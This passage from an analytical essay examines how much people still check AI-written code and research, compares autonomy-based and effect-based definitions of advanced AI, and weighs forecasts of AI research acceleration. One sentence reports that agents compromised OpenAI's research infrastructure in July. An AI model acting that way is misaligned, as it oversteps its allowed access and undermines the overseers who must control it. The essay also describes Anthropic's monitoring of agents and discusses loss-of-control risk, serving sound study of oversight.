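Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) avoided that problem in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* by counting only merged pull requests, in projects run by 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of those with no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when they weighted the results by contributor. Among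 42 accounts that submitted pull requests in very large numbers, the reviewed share fell from about 50% to under 30%. The drop was smaller in a fixed set of projects, so some of it came from changes in which projects were active.

The reviews also seem to have become thinner. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the number of human comments per 1,000 lines fell by 64% for code with signs of AI use and by 54% for the rest, while regular contributors typically submitted nearly three times as much code. Together, these figures suggest that people write about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over much more code. This would fit reviewers having a fixed amount of attention, although tidier code may also need fewer comments. Only 17% of pull requests had traceable AI use by the end, so AI probably wrote some of the remaining code too.

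Companies report how much code AI writes more often than how much of it people check. *Vibe Coding* gives two figures for AI-written code. Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. Stripe, a payments company, merges more than 1,300 pull requests a week that contain no human-written code, though people may still review them. Some people at AI companies have moved away from reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he will "barely look at raw code anymore".

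The price of insurance would be a better guide, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. Suppose an insurer charges $20 to cover errors in an unchecked AI-written tax return, and a person's check costs $60. The insurer must expect to pay out less than $20 on average, and most customers would buy the cover instead of the check. Falling premiums for unchecked work would suggest that the limit is loosening. If insurers refused to cover it, or auditors' fees rose much faster than other wages, the limit would probably be binding. Catalini's group expects businesses to form around taking on this liability. But a premium reflects only the losses that somebody can prove and recover, so it could stay low while harm spread to people who never make a claim.

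A company can also test the limit directly. It could take 2,000 changes it considers low-risk, release a random half without human review, and count the failures in each group. If 20 of the reviewed changes and 40 of the unreviewed ones failed, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, and the company could compare the cost of 20 extra failures with the cost of 1,000 reviews. If the failure counts were similar, the reviews were adding little, and the company could stop doing them for that kind of change.

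## Must AI work unchecked to be transformative?

Some of the best-known definitions of advanced AI require it to work on its own, while others require only a large effect.

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It sets no success rate, so people can easily disagree about whether AI already qualifies. It also leaves open how much checking is compatible with "highly autonomous", since managers check employees' work too. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by Ajeya Cotra of METR, recounts that Dean Ball claimed Claude Opus 4.5 basically met the definition, and that she and many others who worry about AI risk disagreed.

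The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a milestone called the automated coder, an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. No human coders would be left to review the code, although researchers could still judge the results. The milestone doesn't specify a success rate, but the group's forecasts depend on when AI's 80% time horizon will reach a required length. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, cut his estimate of that length from three years to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6.

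In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". That description allows any amount of checking. Some of his more concrete examples did require autonomy, such as AI that could do all the work of human scientists unaided, but he noted that scientists working with such a system might make even faster progress.

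Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress and sustains it. This threshold too depends on the AI's effect, regardless of who checks its work.

Cotra's *Six milestones* essay in Planned Obsolescence defines autonomy by what would happen if people stopped working. AI reaches adequacy in a field when it can keep making some progress without people. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow the field more than losing the people, and supremacy when the field would do better without people.

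| Definition | What AI has to do | Required success rate | Can people still check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's AGI | Outperform people at most valuable work, with high autonomy | None | Unclear |
| Automated coder | Replace a leading AI company's coding staff | None, though forecasts use 80% | Not the coders |
| Adequacy in AI research | Make some progress with no people | None | Yes, but AI must be able to continue without them |
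| Parity in AI research | Matter more to progress than all the people do | None | Yes, if AI matters more |
| Transformative AI | Cause change on the scale of the industrial revolution | None | Yes |
| Anthropic's threshold | Double the pace of AI progress | None | Yes |

### Two ways the milestones could come apart

Suppose a report takes a person ten hours to write, and an AI's attempts at it each have an independent 50% chance of being acceptable. The person spends an hour on instructions and half an hour checking each attempt. An acceptable report takes two attempts on average, so it takes two hours of the person's time, and output per person rises fivefold. But the AI still needs people to write the instructions and reject the bad reports.

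Suppose AI can finish 500-hour consulting projects alone and gets 95% of them right. Clients can't tell which ones are wrong without a check that takes 80% as long as doing the project by hand, about the same share as for the legal brief. Each accepted project then needs about 421 hours of checking, including time spent on rejected ones, and output per person rises by only 19%.

| Definition | Fails half the time, but cheap to check | Finishes projects alone, but costly to check |
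|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's AGI | No | Probably |
| Automated coder | No | Yes, if it does as well on coding |
| Adequacy | No | Yes |
| Parity | No | Only if people would use unchecked results |
| Transformative AI | Yes, if it spreads through much of the economy | No |
| Anthropic's threshold | Yes, if it works for AI research and nothing else slows progress | No |

The AI that writes reports fails the parity test even though it does most of the work. Output would fall by 80% without the AI, but by 100% without the people. Cotra points out that farming is already like this. She thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machines, but would fall to nothing without people, so farm machines haven't even reached adequacy.

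To estimate how far apart the dates could be, suppose the gains from easy checking begin when AI's 50% time horizon reaches the length of the job, while an autonomous worker has to succeed 98% of the time. On the METR curve used earlier, with β at 0.86, the 98% horizon is about 90 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so the horizon would have to double six or seven more times before AI could do the job unchecked. That would take about two and a half years at a doubling time of 4.5 months, which one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters uses, or three and a half years at METR's average rate since 2019. Both estimates extrapolate the curve well beyond the data.

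If checking is the obstacle, there is no similar trend to extend. If the time needed to check a consulting project fell by 10% a year, output per person would take about 14 years to rise fivefold. That rise could happen much sooner if clients came to trust the AI and stopped checking.

AI can also match people on a benchmark well before the economy shows much effect. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 reached parity with experts on GDPval while AI's economic effects remained muted. The effort of checking AI's work is one possible reason, but companies also take time to adopt new tools, and a benchmark leaves out much of a real job.

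### OpenAI's research intern and Anthropic's index

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published measures of how much AI contributes to the company's own research. Both described AI that does long stretches of work under human supervision.

OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a required success rate. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI counted these as successes, which is reasonable for an intern, but a forecaster waiting for an autonomous worker should not. The figure also doesn't measure how much help people gave, because a one-line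 correction and an hour of work both count as interventions.

People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. High-level planning is a tiny share of what the agents write. Yet by mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 standard workdays for every day a person worked. Before June, their total running time had been less than the time people worked. OpenAI expects research to speed up less than figures like these suggest, because the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

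OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI describes a system that works "under human supervision", although the name suggests full autonomy. OpenAI could therefore meet this goal too while people still checked the results.

Anthropic's index uses a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it identifies a problem, decides what to do, and develops, tests and deploys the solution without a person. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3. None of the measured work reached AL5.

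Supervision of AI agents can range from automatic screening of every action to human review of a few transcripts. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor screened every action and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reached a person. These systems screen for dangerous behaviour, not weak research, so the figures don't measure how carefully people check the results.

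The index also measures who does the work, not how fast research moves. If Anthropic always wanted a person to approve each deployment, the AL5 share could stay at zero even with AI doing everything else and research moving ten times as fast.

### Twice the pace, with people still in charge

In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR concluded that in October the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remained in control and that much of the gain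 came from using AI as an assistant.

Anthropic may therefore have reached its twofold threshold even though none of its research was fully autonomous. This resembles the example of the unreliable report writer, but the gain is smaller.

Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold is disputed. Its public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra's own view that Anthropic has crossed it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that AI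 is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", and promised a report on where the company stands relative to its policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Outsiders can't settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The main published measure is Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR warns that the index focuses on checkable tasks, so it may overstate progress on other work.

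### The case for requiring autonomy

One reason to require autonomy is that when people have to check AI's work, their time limits the gains, as the 1/s bound shows. Human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Even if people must check AI's work, the limit on gains can be very high. In one future Anthropic has described, according to The Decoder, people keep directing AI, and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Almost anyone would call that transformative if it happened across the economy. But each person would have about 24 minutes to direct and check what used to be a week's work, or about two and a half minutes if the company did the work of 100,000. Nobody can check a week's work in two and a half minutes unless software does nearly all of the checking. So gains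 that large would require AI that is close to autonomous, even if people were officially in charge.

Autonomy may also be necessary for AI research to sustain itself. If each result needs a person's judgement, twice as many AI researchers won't produce twice as much research. Without that constraint, a company could add researchers as fast as it could add computers. Cotra thinks parity in AI research would be like having millions of researchers instead of thousands, and that within another year AI would do better without people.

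However, METR's findings suggest that AI can speed up its own development before it reaches that point. METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and its view changed several times as it received more information. A milestone that requires autonomy is therefore more useful for judging how far the acceleration could go than for judging when it starts.

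The other main reason is risk. If AI can't get far without people, people have a chance to notice a problem and withhold their help. The strictest milestone of this kind is self-sufficient AI, which could keep itself running and growing if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen.

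But AI can do serious harm long before it is self-sufficient. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, when people were still helping with more than half of the longer tasks that agents completed. An AI too unreliable to replace a researcher can still do damage when nobody is watching. Rapid progress can also add to the danger while people remain involved. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised Anthropic's argument about the risk from automated research for overlooking the possibility that progress would accelerate substantially before full automation.

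### The case against requiring it

The strongest objection to an autonomy condition is that it can miss very large effects. The mechanisation of farming would fail Cotra's test, even though it changed how most people in rich countries live. A forecaster who waited for AL5 work at Anthropic would also have missed a probable doubling in the company's pace of progress.

Supporters of an autonomy condition can reply that effects are hard to measure and attribute. METR needed weeks of access to estimate the acceleration at one company, and it still couldn't say precisely how much of it AI had caused. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, says evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Economic statistics take even longer to show a change. By contrast, a company can test autonomy directly by giving an AI a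 project and refusing to help, as Kirgis and colleagues did.

Some measures don't require choosing between autonomy and effects. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking several things, including the share of AI research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of people. A rise would suggest that machines were taking over more of the work, whether or not staff checked it. But the share would also rise if chips became more expensive or a company trained a larger model, so it isn't enough evidence on its own.

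People may also keep checking when they don't need to. A court rule that lawyers must verify their citations would still apply even if AI never invented a case. Companies may keep a person in charge of releases because their customers, insurers or regulators want one. If a milestone requires that nobody checks the work, the law could delay it indefinitely, however good AI became.

Cotra's definitions avoid this problem because they depend on what would happen without the people. She had earlier counted AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. Under that definition, people can check as much of AI's work as they like if their checks add little. But no company will fire its researchers to find out. Cotra also thinks people won't easily notice when AI first reaches adequacy, because nobody would bother handing research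 over to AI that could barely do it. Companies can run smaller tests, such as releasing a random half of low-risk changes without review, but these show only whether people are needed for that kind of change.

Autonomy therefore makes most sense as a requirement for milestones about losing control or about research that could continue without people. It is a poor requirement for economic transformation, where people's involvement is a cost and what matters is its size.

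### Could cheap-to-check work speed up AI research on its own?

If AI could transform AI research just by doing the parts that are easy to check, a milestone that requires AI to work autonomously would miss the most important effect. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lists several such parts. AI can write a fast version of an experiment from a precise description and compare its results at small scale with those of a slow version that already works. It can also build simple internal tools, and try out different prompts when there is a good benchmark that takes few resources to run.

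Much other work doesn't qualify. Finding out whether a change has made a full-scale training run more efficient, for example, can take expensive experiments. Greenblatt isn't sure whether building practice tasks for reinforcement learning qualifies, because it is hard to tell whether a task is sound, and nobody knows how much harm a large share of flawed ones would do.

He therefore expects AI that excelled only at easy-to-check software work to speed up research moderately, until something else held it back. Even if AI did such work instantly, the pace would double only if that work had been taking up half of researchers' effort.

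This assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. Greenblatt imagines an extreme case in which AI does easy-to-check tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people but is no better than current AI at anything else. He thinks progress would accelerate massively, probably through a very different kind of research, such as huge numbers of small experiments. Real AI has nowhere near that advantage, and researchers would still need to find small experiments whose results hold at full scale.

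Another route is for AI to get more out of expensive experiments. To do this better than the best people, it would need judgement at least as good as theirs, which Greenblatt thought in April was at least several years away at the current rate. But he believes that much progress comes from fairly routine research. If so, AI with an average engineer's judgement and much greater speed could help a great deal, with people supplying ideas while the AI worked on large parts of a project for the equivalent of months.

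The acceleration at Anthropic fits this last possibility better than the idea that having work that is easy to check is enough by itself. METR was told that the gains came mainly from AI assistance, and according to McCandlish, it concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The gain was surprisingly large, though. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

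In informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were right, a doubling of the overall pace would be consistent with AI speeding up about 55% of the work twelvefold and the rest not at all. People tend to overestimate such gains, so AI probably speeds up more of the work, but by less than twelvefold. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from work that is easy to check.

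### How the definition moves the forecast

Cotra writes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Greenblatt's post lists his median dates beside hers for two kinds of parity, one covering AI research and the other covering the whole chain of production behind AI, including chip factories and power plants. Greenblatt's version of the second also includes winning wars.

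| Milestone | Cotra's median | Greenblatt's median |
|---|---|---|
| Parity in AI research | Early 2030 | Early 2031 |
| Parity in producing AI | Mid 2032 | Late 2034 |

Cotra's and Greenblatt's dates for the research milestone are about a year apart. Using the broader milestone instead adds about two and a half years to Cotra's date and nearly four to Greenblatt's, so the definition matters more here than the choice of forecaster.

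Requiring more autonomy makes less difference to Greenblatt's forecast. He gave a 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028, and about 26% for AI so capable that firing all the researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. He expects AI to improve quickly after parity, so the stricter milestone would follow soon.

Defining a milestone by AI's effect instead of its autonomy can move the date much further. If Anthropic reached a sustained twofold acceleration in 2026, it did so more than three years before Cotra's median for research parity and more than four before Greenblatt's. But both made those forecasts before METR's report, and either may now expect parity sooner. In an extrapolation of Anthropic's index, also quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Benjamin Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and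 plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. That would shrink the gap to little more than a year, although the index covers only a few months and progress could slow as AI reaches the tasks that are hardest to check.

The forecast date of the automated coder also depends on the required success rate. If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, Kokotajlo's change from a three-year to a one-year horizon brings the date forward by about seven months. Requiring a 50% success rate instead of 80% would bring it forward by about another ten months, since the 50% horizon is roughly five times as long as the 80% horizon.

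The gap between the median dates of two milestones can differ from the median time between them. Suppose one milestone is equally likely to take 2, 4 or 12 years, and the next is equally likely to take another 1, 2 or 8 years, however long the first took. The median wait for the first milestone is 4 years and the median time between the two is 2 years, but the median wait for the second is 10 years, because a long delay at either stage makes the total wait long. Greenblatt's median for AI that outperforms the top experts is about three and a half years after his median for research parity. Yet he expects only about 1.75 years between them if parity arrives before 2035, so subtracting the median dates would suggest about twice as much time to prepare.
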